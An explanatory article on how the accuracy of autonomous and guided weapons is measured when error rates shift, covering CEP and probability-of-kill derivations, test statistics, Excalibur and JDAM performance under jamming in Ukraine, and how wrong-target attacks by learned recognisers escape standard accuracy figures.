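# Measuring the accuracy of autonomous weapons whose error rates are not stable

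## Weapon accuracy, autonomous weapons and stable errors

Weapon accuracy is how often, and how closely, a weapon strikes what its user meant it to strike. Militaries measure it so that planners can work out, for instance, how many bombs to assign to a bridge or how many interceptors to keep beside a port. Much of this planning uses two measures. Circular error probable (CEP) is the radius of the circle around the aimpoint inside which half of the shots should land. Probability of kill (Pk) is the chance that one engagement, meaning one use of a weapon against a target, produces a defined effect on the intended target. Planners define the effect, which may be stopping a vehicle rather than destroying it.

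Both numbers are based on tests. Engineers fire a weapon many times on a range, or run simulations that draw on such firings, and use the results to predict future shots. The prediction works only if errors in the field follow the same pattern as errors on the range. That is often a fair assumption for a shell or bomb that flies to a point a person has chosen. It is much harder to defend for a weapon that picks its own targets with software trained on examples. Such a weapon can fly accurately to the wrong target, and how often it does so may depend on the weather, the enemy's camouflage or the software version. The central question in this subject is therefore when a figure measured on a test range predicts accuracy in the next engagement.

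### One engagement, stage by stage

This example uses an invented weapon and notional numbers. The weapon, a small uncrewed aircraft with a warhead, searches a stretch of road for an enemy armoured vehicle. A military launches it 1,000 times, and each time exactly one such vehicle is somewhere on the road.

| Stage | What has to go right | Figure that describes it | Launches still succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|
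| Search | The aircraft flies its route and its sensor works | Reliability | 900 |
| Detection | The sensor data show the vehicle as distinct from the background | Probability of detection | 720 |
| Identification | A person or the software classes the object as an enemy armoured vehicle | Probability of correct identification | 648 |
| Aiming and impact | The aircraft steers to its aimpoint and strikes the vehicle | CEP, probability of hit | 486 |
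| Effect | The warhead disables the vehicle | Probability of kill given a hit | 243 |

Reliability is the chance that the equipment works as designed throughout the mission. It applies to every row, but for simplicity the table includes it only in the first. Probability of hit is the chance that a shot strikes the target. It depends on CEP and the size of the target, since a CEP of ten metres is ample against an aircraft hangar but poor against a single tank.

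Pk is easy to misread because it depends on where the counting starts. Counting from launch, this weapon disables its target 243 times in 1,000, a Pk of about 0.24. Counting only the 648 launches in which the aircraft found and correctly identified the vehicle, the Pk is 0.375. Counting only hits, it is 0.5. Any of these could appear in a briefing as "the Pk", so someone who compares two weapons without checking the starting point may be comparing one weapon's entire mission with the last few seconds of the other's.

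The table also leaves out attacks on objects that are not valid targets, for which the standard term is wrong-target attacks. Suppose that in 30 of the 1,000 launches the aircraft classed a tractor as an armoured vehicle and flew into the middle of it. CEP would not get worse, because analysts measure it from the aimpoint, and the aircraft hit its aimpoint on the tractor exactly. In calculating Pk, analysts would count the 30 launches as failures to disable the armoured vehicle, just as they would count 30 crashes in an empty field. Neither of these two main accuracy figures distinguishes a wrong-target attack from a harmless miss.

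### Repeated shots, and what a prediction assumes

This example covers only the shooting, not the search. A test team fires 100 shots at a cross painted on the desert floor and finds a CEP of ten metres. If the shots scatter in the bell-shaped pattern assumed in the simplest version of the measure, about 50 land within ten metres of the cross, 44 between ten and twenty metres, and six between twenty and thirty. Only about one shot in 500 lands beyond thirty metres. A list like this, of every possible outcome and how often each occurs, is called a probability distribution, or an error distribution when the outcomes are errors.

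To get from the 100 shots to a prediction, the team has to assume two things.

One is independence, which means that the result of one shot gives no information about the result of another. Say a crew fires four shots, each with an even chance of landing inside the ten-metre circle. If the shots are independent, the chance that all four land outside is one half to the fourth power, or one in sixteen. But suppose the crew loads the same target coordinates into all four, and the coordinates are accurate enough half of the time to put every shot inside the circle and wrong enough the other half to put every shot outside. Each shot still has an even chance of landing inside, but the chance that all four miss is now one in two. In this case, firing four shots gives a commander no more assurance of at least one success than firing one.

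The other assumption is that the error distribution is stable, meaning that it is the same in use as in the tests that measured it. Suppose the desert range was calm, but the unit that receives the weapon fights on a windy coast, where half of the shots land within eighteen metres. The test figure of ten metres was correct, but only for the conditions on the range.

A weapon's errors can be stable without being independent, and the reverse is also possible. The bad coordinates might turn up at the same rate for twenty years, both on and off the test range, which would make the errors stable but not independent. On the windy coast, each shot may scatter independently of the others, but in a pattern that no tester has measured.

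More testing helps with only part of this. With 100 independent shots, the share that lands inside a given circle is typically off by about five percentage points from the true long-run share; with 10,000 shots, the typical error is half a point. The extra shots improve the estimate only for conditions on the test range. If they are all fired in calm air, they don't show how wind affects accuracy, and the more precise figure may do harm if a planner assumes that its precision makes it relevant to other conditions.

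Even older weapons never have perfectly stable errors. Barrels wear, and a satellite-guided bomb has one pattern of misses under a clear signal and another when an enemy jams it. Assuming stability is still workable because gunners and engineers know most of the causes of variation, can measure them, and can correct for them or publish a separate figure for each case. Wind also does not change in response to the weapon, whereas an enemy studies the weapon and adapts.

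### What makes a weapon autonomous

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which sets American policy on autonomous weapons, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after someone has switched it on, can choose targets and attack them with no more action from an operator. This includes weapons that a person supervises and can stop, if they can attack without further input. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not.

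The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the American definitions depend on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on how sophisticated the technology is. International forums have no agreed definition. Under the directive, a homing missile with an advanced seeker can be semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it likely that the seeker will encounter only the targets the crew picked.

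It is not always clear whether a weapon counts as autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is uncertain whether drones searching for individual tanks are still attacking the group that a person selected. Policy can also change whether a weapon counts as autonomous without any change to its hardware. The Altius, a drone made by the American defence company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself, but an operator must still make the final decision to attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive.

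This wording may change. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that gave the department 90 days to update the directive. The paper proposes extending the definition from the drone or munition to the software that assigns targets to many of them at once. If the department adopts that proposal, it may need to measure the accuracy of a command system that has no warhead.

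Autonomy affects how accuracy is measured mainly through the identification row of the table. When an operator picks the target, misidentifications are human errors, and a tester can reasonably start counting the weapon's errors from the moment of aiming, but misidentifications count as the weapon's errors too if it selects the target itself. The U.S. Department of Defense directive already allows for this. It defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against persons or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, and its definition of "failure" covers decoys, spoofing and unanticipated battlefield situations as well as malfunctions and coding errors. A weapon that attacks a decoy with every component working has failed under this definition, even though the mission would count as a success in a reliability figure based only on breakdowns.

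### Written rules and learned recognisers

Autonomy in this sense is decades old and does not need machine learning. According to Just Security, the Israeli Harpy drone, which from the early 1990s could detect and attack radar transmitters, was arguably an autonomous weapon by the American definition. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on lethal autonomous weapons, gives Israel's rocket-defence system, Iron Dome, as another older example. According to the entry, radar detects an object, and the system then determines whether it is a viable target from factors such as its direction and speed.

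A selection rule of this kind can be short enough to print. A hypothetical rule might be to attack any transmitter whose signal is within a certain frequency band and above a certain strength. The rule's error rate can change when the surroundings change. For example, if a friendly ship arrives with a radar in the same band, the weapon may attack it. But an engineer who reads the rule can foresee this danger and list what else transmits in the band.

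A recogniser, by contrast, is a learned model that decides whether an object in the sensor data is a target, and of what kind. Engineers collect many images with labels such as "tank", "truck" and "tractor", then run a procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. They do not write down what a tank looks like. Given a new image, the model produces a score for each kind of object, and a weapon might attack when the score for a valid target passes a set level. There may still be a threshold, as in the radar rule, but the score depends on thousands or millions of internal numbers, and engineers cannot tell by reading them which changes of scene will make the score unreliable. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists among its main challenges that such "black box" components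 lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios.

Sources partly disagree about how close militaries have come to fielding fully autonomous weapons. In February 2025, Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that can reportedly use AI to perceive, select and engage targets without an operator. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous. CSIS says in one place that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on board a drone, though Russia is the closest, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Narrower functions are less disputed. CSIS reports that automatic target recognition is already routine in Ukraine.

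An onboard recogniser makes the stability assumption also vulnerable to distribution shift, which is any difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. For example, the training images might show vehicles from above on dry roads in summer, while the enemy might park under netting in snow. Viewing angle, weather and camouflage are operating conditions, the facts about target, sensor and surroundings that affect performance. The guidebook's description of military settings includes varied terrain, lighting and electromagnetic interference, rapidly changing conditions, and adversaries who will try to disrupt and exploit the system.

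### Frozen models and changing ones

A recogniser's error rate can change in the field even if its developers stop changing the model before fielding it. A frozen model keeps the same internal numbers and in principle gives the same answer each time it receives exactly the same image, but the images it receives can change. Suppose a recogniser correctly identifies 90 per cent of armoured vehicles in the open and 50 per cent of those under netting. On a range where 80 of 100 vehicles stand in the open and the rest are under netting, it identifies 82 correctly. Against an enemy who hides 80 of every 100 under netting, it identifies 58 correctly. The overall success rate falls even though the model and its success rate in each condition stay the same.

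Updates add a second source of change. The U.S. Department of Defense guidebook recommends releasing small software changes on a short cycle, for example when a commander orders new tactics because the threat has changed. This is useful because a recogniser that fails against netting should not have to wait years for a correction. But retraining produces a different model, which may do better against netting and worse on, say, burnt-out wrecks, and the range record covers only the previous model.

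Some systems could also learn in use, adjusting their internal numbers between missions or even during one. Two aircraft that left the factory with identical software could then develop different error distributions, and neither would quite match its test record. The guidebook briefly addresses this case by citing a 2023 political declaration on military AI, endorsed by 58 nations, which calls for leaders to make sure, for example through monitoring, that self-learning or continuously updating systems have not lost critical safety features. With a frozen recogniser, a tester can at least fix the software version and study how its errors vary with the conditions. If the model learns in use, the version changes too, possibly in response to those same conditions, so a figure from the test range describes the model as it was on the day of the test.

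## How circular error probable and probability of kill are calculated

CEP and Pk both come from short calculations in which each step depends on a condition about how the shots scatter. For a weapon that flies to an aimpoint someone has already chosen, these conditions are few enough to examine one at a time. Neither calculation includes errors in identifying the target.

### Deriving CEP

Each shot lands a distance x to the left or right of the aimpoint and a distance y beyond or short of it. CEP is based on the straight-line miss distance, r = √(x² + y²), so calculating it requires deriving the distribution of r from the joint distribution of x and y.

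Analysts usually begin by assuming that x and y each follow a normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve whose width is measured by the standard deviation, σ. About 68 per cent of values lie within one σ of the mean. Washburn (2002), in *Notes on Firing Theory*, teaching notes from the U.S. Naval Postgraduate School, justifies the assumption by pointing out that a firing error is usually the sum of several more or less independent parts, and such sums tend towards the normal curve. He adds that not all firing errors are normal. Denney (1970), in *A Review of Literature on the Theory of Hit and Kill Probabilities*, reports that test data had confirmed the assumption for the round-to-round scatter of many systems.

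Two more conditions make the algebra easy. One is zero bias, meaning that the shots centre on the aimpoint. The other is equal spread, meaning that σ is the same in both directions and an error to the left or right gives no information about an error long or short. The density of shots at any point then depends only on how far the point is from the aimpoint:

f(x, y) = e^(−(x² + y²)/2σ²) / (2πσ²)

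A thin ring of radius r and width dr has an area of 2πr dr. Multiplying this by the density gives the chance that a shot lands in the ring, (r/σ²) e^(−r²/2σ²) dr. Adding up all the rings from the centre out to a radius R gives

P(R) = 1 − e^(−R²/2σ²)

CEP is the radius at which this chance equals one half. Setting e^(−CEP²/2σ²) to ½ and solving gives CEP = σ√(2 ln 2), or

CEP = 1.1774σ

Putting CEP back into the formula in place of σ gives the version that planners find most convenient:

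P(R) = 1 − 0.5^(R²/CEP²)

At twice the CEP the exponent is four, so one shot in sixteen lands outside that radius. This is why about six shots in a hundred fell beyond twenty metres in the earlier desert range example.

The last condition, constant σ, is needed only when someone applies the formula to a future shot.

### What happens when σ changes

If a weapon has a CEP of 10 metres on the test range, the exponent for landing within 15 metres of the aimpoint is 15²/10², or 2.25, which gives a 79 per cent chance. If σ doubles in the field, CEP doubles to 20 metres, the exponent falls to 15²/20², or about 0.56, and the chance falls to 32 per cent.

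| Shots | CEP | Chance of landing within 15 m | Chance of landing beyond 30 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range conditions | 10 m | 79% | 0.2% |
| σ doubled | 20 m | 32% | 21% |
| Equal numbers of each, pooled | 13.6 m | 56% | 11% |

An analyst with equal numbers of shots from both conditions might pool them and report a single CEP, the radius that contains half of the combined shots. This is the r that solves 0.5^(r²/100) + 0.5^(r²/400) = 1, or about 13.6 metres. The figure is calculated correctly but describes neither condition, since a circle of that radius contains 72 per cent of the shots under range conditions and 28 per cent when σ has doubled.

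Pooled shots also don't follow a normal distribution. If a planner puts 13.6 metres into the formula, it predicts that about 3.5 per cent of shots will land beyond 30 metres, but nearly 11 per cent of the pooled shots land there. The error is small near the middle of the pattern and large at the edges, so the figure is a poor guide to how close friendly troops or civilians can safely be.

### Estimating CEP from test shots

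In practice, testers have to estimate σ. Taub and Thomas (1983) give an example with a made-up sample of ten rounds in *Confidence Intervals for CEP When the Errors Are Elliptical Normal*, a report from the U.S. Naval Surface Weapons Center. They square every x and y, add up the squares and divide by twice the number of rounds, since each round has two measurements. The square root of the result is the estimate of σ, 98 feet, and multiplying it by 1.1774 gives a CEP of about 115.5 feet.

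Ten rounds give only a rough estimate of the circular error probable. Taub and Thomas calculate 95 per cent confidence limits of 88 and 167 feet, so the upper limit is nearly twice the lower one. With 100 rounds, the same method would give limits roughly 9 per cent below and 11 per cent above the estimate. They stress that the limits are valid only if the errors are circular and normal. In their sample, the average squared errors in the two directions, about 9,565 and 9,689 square feet, are close enough to give no reason to doubt this.

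Some testers use the median of the observed miss distances to avoid assuming that the errors are normally distributed. Ballistipedia's *Circular Error Probable*, a reference page on shot statistics, describes an estimator of this kind. Such an estimator gives only the 50 per cent circle. Without an assumed distribution, no formula converts that circle into the chance of landing within some other distance.

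### Errors that are not circular, or not centred

Rounds and bombs often scatter more along the line of fire than across it, which makes the pattern an ellipse. No simple formula gives the exact CEP for an ellipse, so analysts compute it numerically or use an approximation. Taub and Thomas compare five approximations. The obvious one averages the variances in the two directions and treats the pattern as a circle, but it quickly becomes less accurate as the ellipse lengthens.

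Say that σ is 20 metres along the line of fire and 5 metres across it. The exact CEP is about 14.5 metres, but the obvious approximation gives 17.2. A different formula, which Taub and Thomas describe as common in the missile community, takes 0.565 times the larger spread plus 0.612 times the smaller and gives 14.4. (It uses other multipliers for very long ellipses.)

Even the exact CEP can mislead when the pattern is this long. Suppose the target is a road 20 metres wide. About 95 per cent of shots land on it if it runs along the line of fire, because only the 5-metre spread matters, but about 38 per cent do if it runs across the line of fire. The CEP is 14.5 metres in both cases. According to Washburn, people have used the circular formula on problems where the down-range error is much larger than the cross-range error, even though tables of the correct values exist.

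Bias causes a different problem, partly because writers disagree about where to centre the circle. Strohm's (2013) U.S. Army Research Laboratory report, *An Introduction to the Sources of Delivery Error for Direct-Fire Ballistic Projectiles*, centres it on the average point of impact but notes an older usage that centres it on the desired point. The two definitions agree when there is no bias. If the sights of the weapon with a 10-metre CEP shift every shot 10 metres to the left, its CEP is still 10 metres around the middle of the group but about 13.5 metres around the aimpoint, and the chance of landing within 15 metres of the aimpoint drops from 79 to 58 per cent. Strohm calls the tightness of the group precision and the closeness of its centre to the desired point accuracy, so a manufacturer who quotes CEP around the group's own centre is reporting only precision.

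### Fixed bias, variable bias and random error

To predict how the pattern will change, engineers need to know what produces it. They list the causes in an error budget, which gives each cause of inaccuracy and how much it contributes. Strohm sorts the causes by how often they change:

| Type of error | When it changes | Examples | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bias | Never, for a given weapon | The sideways drift of a spinning bullet | Measure it once and correct the sights |
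| Variable bias | Between engagements, but not within one | A misjudged range or wind | Watch where the first shots land and adjust |
| Random error | With every shot | Unsteady aim, small differences between rounds | Better ammunition or a steadier mount |

Engineers add the biases from different causes of error, but when the causes are unrelated, they combine the spreads by squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root. For each cause, they also need to know how far the shot moves per unit of error, which Strohm calls a unit effect.

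Suppose a crew typically misjudges the wind by 2 metres per second, and each metre per second moves the shot 3 metres, so the wind contributes a spread of 6 metres. If variation in muzzle velocity contributes 3 metres and differences between rounds contribute 2, the total spread is √(36 + 9 + 4), or 7 metres. Eliminating the differences between rounds would reduce the total only to 6.7 metres, while halving the wind error would reduce it to 4.7, so an army with these errors should buy wind sensors before better shells.

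The budget also shows how a well-run test can understate the weapon's error. If the team fires all its shots in one afternoon from one batch of ammunition, the wind error and the velocity error may be nearly the same for every shot. They then shift the whole group without widening it, so its spread is about 2 metres instead of 7. Its CEP, measured around its own centre and assuming equal spread in both directions, is 2.4 metres instead of 8.2. Firing more shots that afternoon would not help. The team has to test on other days, with other crews and batches, and the number of days matters more than the number of shots.

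The square-root rule in Strohm's method fails when causes of error are correlated, and analysts who split a cause into smaller parts can count it twice. But every entry in the budget is a measurable physical quantity. If the wind on a new battlefield is twice as variable as on the range, an engineer can double the wind entry and recalculate before anyone fires.

### From CEP to probability of kill

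Counting from the moment of aiming, Pk is the product of three figures from the earlier table:

Pk = reliability × probability of hit × probability of kill given a hit

Pk is 0.60 for a weapon with a reliability of 0.95, a 0.79 chance of landing within 15 metres, and a 0.8 chance of disabling the target if it lands there. If σ doubles, the chance of landing within 15 metres falls to 0.32 and Pk to about 0.25. In reality Pk would probably fall further, because shots landing inside the circle would on average be further from its centre and so less likely to disable the target.

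A bullet has to touch its target, so hit and kill are naturally separate. With a blast or fragmentation weapon, the damage fades with distance. Analysts describe this with a damage function, which gives the chance of a kill at each miss distance, and average it over the pattern of misses to get Pk. In the simplest version, the "cookie cutter", every target inside a set radius is killed and every target outside survives. If that radius is 15 metres, the CEP is 10 metres and the weapon always functions, Pk is 79 per cent. Washburn also gives a version in which the damage fades smoothly. With the same total lethal area and the same CEP, that version gives a Pk of 61 per cent. Two weapons with identical accuracy can therefore have quite different Pks, and some of the difference may come from the analyst's choice of damage function.

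Multiplying the terms is safe only if they all describe the same conditions. Suppose a weapon always functions in warm weather and hits 80 per cent of the time, but in the cold it functions 60 per cent of the time and hits in 40 per cent of those cases. If half of its launches are in warm weather and half in cold, it functions and hits in 52 per cent of them. Now suppose one team measures an average reliability of 80 per cent. Another team tests the guidance on working weapons only, in equal numbers warm and cold, and finds an average hit rate of 60 per cent. Multiplying the two averages gives 48 per cent. The error is small here, but it grows as the conditions differ more, and in other cases the product can be too high.

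### Firing more than one

When a single shot is not reliable enough, planners assign several. If each has the same chance p of killing the target, and the shots are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

With the Pk of 0.60 from the example, three shots give a 94 per cent chance of a kill. If σ doubles, Pk falls to 0.25 and the same three shots give a 57 per cent chance. A planner who wants at least 90 per cent then needs nine shots instead of three, so an error in σ can triple the ammunition needed.

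The formula overstates the chance of a kill when the shots share an error, such as the wrong coordinates in the earlier example. Denney describes a derivation by the analyst F. McNolty in which, for a target whose location is uncertain, the true chance of a kill is usually lower than the formula's answer and never higher.

### What 299 successes prove

Tests of reliable equipment may produce no failures to count. Suppose a team wants to show that a fuze fails less than 1 per cent of the time, and it runs 299 trials without a failure. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 per cent, the chance of this result would be 0.99^299, or 4.95 per cent, and at any higher failure rate the chance would be smaller. The team can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. The confidence level describes the procedure, which will wrongly pass a fuze less than 5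 per cent of the time if the fuze's true failure rate is 1 per cent or higher.

To show with 95% confidence that a weapon's failure rate is below one in a hundred, a team needs 299 trials without a failure, and 298 is just short. If one trial fails, the team needs 473 in all to make the same claim. Showing a failure rate below one in a thousand takes 2,995 trials without a failure, which is more than most militaries will ever run for an expensive missile.

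All of this holds only if the trials are drawn independently from the same distribution as the uses the team wants to predict. For example, a weapon that never fails under a clear satellite signal but fails half the time under heavy jamming has a 5 per cent failure rate in the field if it meets heavy jamming in one use out of ten. If all 299 trials take place under a clear signal, the team will see 299 successes and report a failure rate below 1 per cent. If the team had picked its trial conditions at random from those in the field, the chance of 299 successes would have been less than one in four million. The team could not detect the problem from the results of the clear-signal trials alone.

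### Excalibur shells in Ukraine

The American Excalibur artillery shell has no recogniser, but its accuracy changed drastically once an enemy adapted to it. The gun crew enters the target's coordinates before firing. An inertial unit, which tracks the shell's movement, then guides it there with corrections from GPS.

DOT&E's *Excalibur Increment 1b M982E1*, an assessment by the Pentagon's operational test office, covers trials of the shell in Arizona in early 2014. The median miss distance was 2.0 metres across all shells, and 3.7 metres for those fired at a range of 32 kilometres without jamming, against a requirement of 10 metres. Reliability was 97 per cent. The office also found that the shell achieved the required accuracy "irrespective of the presence or absence of GPS jamming".

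The most detailed figures from Ukraine come from confidential Ukrainian military reports that American newspapers obtained in 2024. Kyiv Post, citing the New York Times, says the reports covered nearly 3,000 shells fired on three fronts between December 2022 and August 2023, and that the hit rate fell from 55 per cent in January to 6 per cent in August. Online.UA's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine* gives 7 per cent for July, from the same source. The Washington Post, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal, reported a fall from more than 50 per cent to below 10 per cent and said the Ukrainian assessment blamed Russian jamming. Two artillery commanders told the New York Times that Ukraine's military had stopped using the shells, in a story carried by The Japan Times (2024).

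The exact low point of the hit rate is doubtful. Ukraine's analysts counted hits by direct observation, and they cautioned that crews fired far fewer shells in the later months and that many of these went unobserved. The reported cost per hit rose about sixfold, from $300,000 to $1.9 million, but a fall in the hit rate from 55 to 6 per cent should have raised it about ninefold if the price of a shell stayed the same. Kyiv Post notes that neither newspaper explained what counted as a hit.

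Patt (2024), in *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt*, described a faster decline, telling a congressional subcommittee that Excalibur's success rate fell from 70 per cent to 6 per cent in six weeks. He credited the figures to Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. The account based on the Ukrainian reports is more useful because it gives a sample size, dates and a counting method, though an imperfect one. It supports a fall from a little over half to under a tenth within about seven months, which is far too large for the caveats to explain.

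The Pentagon's test included jamming, but the shells used in Ukraine may not all have been the version it tested. More generally, "with jamming" can mean anything from one weak transmitter to a dense network whose operators watch the results and adjust. The test did not cover the strength and variety of jamming that Russia later produced.

The published accuracy of another American weapon, JDAM, has the same problem. JDAM is a kit that turns an unguided bomb into one that steers by GPS and inertial guidance. According to U.S. Air Force figures quoted by Kyiv Post, its CEP is 5 metres or less with GPS and 30 metres or less without it, for flights of up to 100 seconds and provided that the aircraft gives the bomb a GPS-quality position at release. Giving a separate figure for each condition is good practice. Yet soon after Ukraine began using JDAM in February 2023, some bombs missed by as much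 as 1,200 metres (three quarters of a mile). With a 30-metre CEP and normally distributed errors, a miss of even 150 metres should happen about three times in 100 million. Those bombs were operating in a condition that the published figures don't cover, perhaps because the jammers were sending false GPS signals instead of just blocking the real ones, or because Ukraine's Soviet-designed aircraft could not supply an accurate enough starting position.

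Other weapons did much better against the same enemy. The Sun Journal article reports that nearly 90 per cent of GBU-39 small-diameter bombs dropped from aircraft hit their targets. The stability of a weapon's error rate seems to depend on the weapon and the opposition it faces.

### Why a cause with a name is easier to handle

Excalibur's accuracy was unstable, but people could at least work out what to do about it. Jamming is a radio signal, so engineers can measure its strength and recreate it on a range. They also understand how it causes a miss. Without GPS, small errors in the inertial unit build up over the flight, so engineers can estimate accuracy for flights longer than any tested.

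Soldiers can also respond when the cause of an error is known. The Sun Journal article describes Ukrainian forces using drones to attack known jammers before firing GPS-guided rockets. In May 2023, the makers of JDAM supplied a guidance system that was more resistant to jamming. The U.S. Army has built jamming resistance into one version of a guidance kit for ordinary artillery shells. Britain's Storm Shadow missile can compare the ground below it with a stored map, which makes it less dependent on GPS.

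JDAM's hit rate still fell to its low point in July, two months after the improvement, as Russian forces stepped up their countermeasures over the summer. Patt estimated that a new weapon in Ukraine has about two weeks of peak effectiveness before countermeasures appear. Engineering is much slower. In 2026 the U.S. Army gave General Atomics a contract to validate a long-range shell meant to stay precise when GPS is weak or absent, and Army Times' *General Atomics awarded US Army contract for extended-range artillery round* gives fiscal 2030 as the target for initial use. Published figures can also lag. Molinelli (2025), in *EXCALIBUR HTK variant passes key seeker test*, still gave Excalibur a CEP of as little as 2 metres.

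The diagnosis is also uncertain. Kyiv Post notes that crews may have started with inaccurate coordinates or the wrong target elevation, or skipped steps in a slow programming procedure. Guided shells from other countries also became less effective, including some that did not use GPS, and Ukrainian officials could not say why. But each of these explanations is specific enough for a test team to check by firing shells with surveyed coordinates or with the jammer switched off.

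If the same fall in hit rate had no known cause, testers could not recreate it, and analysts could not tell which of the old results still applied. A commander could not tell beforehand which missions were at risk, and would have no warning until weapons began to miss.

A crew that relies on misses to detect a drop in accuracy will detect it slowly. Keevers, in *Naval Gunfire Support Under Uncertainty*, a 2017 paper from Australia's defence science organisation, models a ship whose chance of hitting is unknown, for example because the ship is new or the enemy has changed tactics. The crew starts with an estimate and revises it after every shot. Keevers finds that commanders who stick with their original estimate can keep firing long after they should have withdrawn. His method is clearly better, but it assumes that the unknown chance of a hit is fixed. Suppose a crew has a record of 55 hits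 in 100 shots, then enemy jamming begins and the next 20 shots all miss. The method gives a revised estimate of 55 in 120, or 46 per cent, because the old hits still count in full. A crew that knows about the jamming can discard the old record immediately.

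## Attacks on the wrong object and the measures that count them

An Excalibur shell that loses its GPS signal still has an aimpoint that a person chose, so its error can be measured as a distance from that point. A recogniser can also choose the wrong object, as when the weapon in the earlier example flew into the middle of a tractor, and that error is not a distance. Including such attacks in CEP usually makes the figure either far too favourable or meaningless.

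### What wrong-target attacks do to CEP

A CEP measured from the weapon's own aimpoint does not reflect attacks on the wrong target. The obvious remedy is to measure every shot from the intended target.

Take a weapon with a CEP of 10 metres and suppose that 5 per cent of its shots now go to a wrong object far away. The new CEP is the radius r that contains half of all the shots. Only the other 95 per cent can land inside it, so

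0.95 × (1 − 0.5^(r²/100)) = 0.5

The solution is about 10.4 metres, so a weapon that attacks the wrong object one time in twenty has a CEP only 40 centimetres worse than a weapon that never does. The result is the same whether the wrong object is 200 metres away or 20 kilometres, because CEP is a median and depends on how many shots land outside the circle, not how far outside they land.

| Share of shots that go to a distant wrong object | CEP measured from the intended target |
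|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0 m |
| 5% | 10.4 m |
| 10% | 10.8 m |
| 20% | 11.9 m |
| 40% | 16.1 m |

Even when 40 per cent of shots go to the wrong objects, the CEP could be mistaken for that of a slightly worse bomb. The measure visibly fails only when the share reaches half, because a circle around the target must then extend to the wrong objects to contain half of the shots.

Taub and Thomas square the errors and average them, which has the opposite problem. If 5 per cent of the shots hit wrong objects, all 2 kilometres from the target, their method gives a CEP of about 370 metres. With that CEP, the standard formula predicts that roughly one shot in 900 will land within 15 metres of the target, when three in four do.

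An analyst who saw a CEP of 370 metres would probably discard the distant shots as outliers, and the CEP would return to 10 metres. This may be sensible for an ordinary gun, because a shot recorded 2 kilometres away could result from a typing error in the coordinates, but when a weapon selects its own targets, the distant shots may be the most important in the sample. It is better to report both the share of attacks that go to the right object and the CEP of the attacks that do.

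### How far off a detector's aimpoint can be

A recogniser can also find the right object and still misplace it. One kind of recogniser, an object detector, draws a box around each object it finds in an image, and a gun can then aim at the centre of the box. In *Analyzing Errors in Controlled Turret System Given Target Location Input*, Karlson, Ban and colleagues (2024) used a simulated gun turret and the output of a real detector to study how much error this adds.

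The detector was trained on 760 colour photographs of an uncrewed aircraft, and it produced 955 boxes when run on those same photographs. For each box, Karlson and colleagues measured the distance from its centre to that of the correct box in the labelled data. They give the errors in mils. A mil is 1/6400 of a circle, or about one metre at the 1,000-metre range they assumed.

The detector's error had a standard deviation of 0.85 mil. The error of the controller, which swings the gun to the aimpoint, had a standard deviation of 0.05 or 0.07 mil, depending on where the gun started. The standard deviations of unrelated errors combine by their squares, so the controller adds almost nothing to the total, and a better turret drive would barely improve this gun's accuracy.

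Most of the detector's boxes were almost perfect, but a few were far off. The mean error was only 0.22 mil, while the largest errors were about 14 mils. The standard deviation was nearly four times the mean, whereas in the circular normal pattern behind the CEP formula, the standard deviation of the miss distance is about half the mean. Excluding the 58 boxes that matched the correct box worst, about 6 per cent of the total, cuts the standard deviation from 0.85 to 0.13 mil. An engineer who entered 0.85 mil in an error budget as if the errors were normally distributed would overestimate the error on most shots and greatly underestimate it on the worst.

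The detector's confidence score was a poor predictor of large errors. Its correlation with the error was −0.29, where −1 would mean that the error falls in a straight line as confidence rises and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Among the 712 boxes with a confidence of at least 0.99, the correlation was −0.07. Some boxes with a confidence of at least 0.8 were off by as much as 6.1 mils, so allowing the gun to fire only at 0.8 or higher would still let through some bad aimpoints. Karlson and colleagues point out that 79 per cent of their boxes had a confidence of at least 0.8, which may have left too few low scores to reveal a stronger relationship.

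### Which detector scores go with hits

Developers of detectors usually measure accuracy by intersection over union and rarely report errors in mils. Intersection over union is the area that the detected and correct boxes share, divided by the total area the two cover. If the boxes are the same size and one is shifted sideways by a quarter of its width, the score is 0.6. Average precision combines how many of the detector's reports are correct with how many of the real objects it finds, counting a report as correct only if its intersection over union reaches a set level.

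To see which scores correlate with hits, Karlson and colleagues sorted nearly 750 detections into five groups by overlap and simulated shots at ranges from 500 to 3,000 metres. The chance of a hit rose from group to group along with average overlap, average confidence and average precision measured across a range of lenient and strict overlap levels. Average precision at the lenient level of 0.5 alone, a commonly reported figure, was nearly useless because it was 0.99 for the second-worst group and 1.0 for the best. Beyond 2,000 metres none of the scores mattered much, because ordinary projectile scatter had already brought the chance of a hit below 10 per cent.

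This evidence is modest because there were only five groups, and they were sorted by overlap, so scores calculated from overlap were bound to rise with them. Overlap is also an imperfect guide to whether a shot hits. In one photograph with a very large target, eleven boxes had an overlap below 0.5 but lay entirely within the target, and their simulated hit probability was 100 per cent. A weapon in flight cannot calculate overlap, because that requires the correct box, so confidence is the only one of these scores available at the moment of firing.

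The study tests one detector on stationary targets, using images from its training data, with no distribution shift. Errors on new images would probably be larger. The hit analysis also excludes detections that missed the target entirely, which made up about 0.3 per cent of the total and had confidence scores below 0.4. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of aiming, but they are the closest thing in the data to wrong-target attacks. The hit probabilities therefore apply only when the detector has found at least part of the right object.

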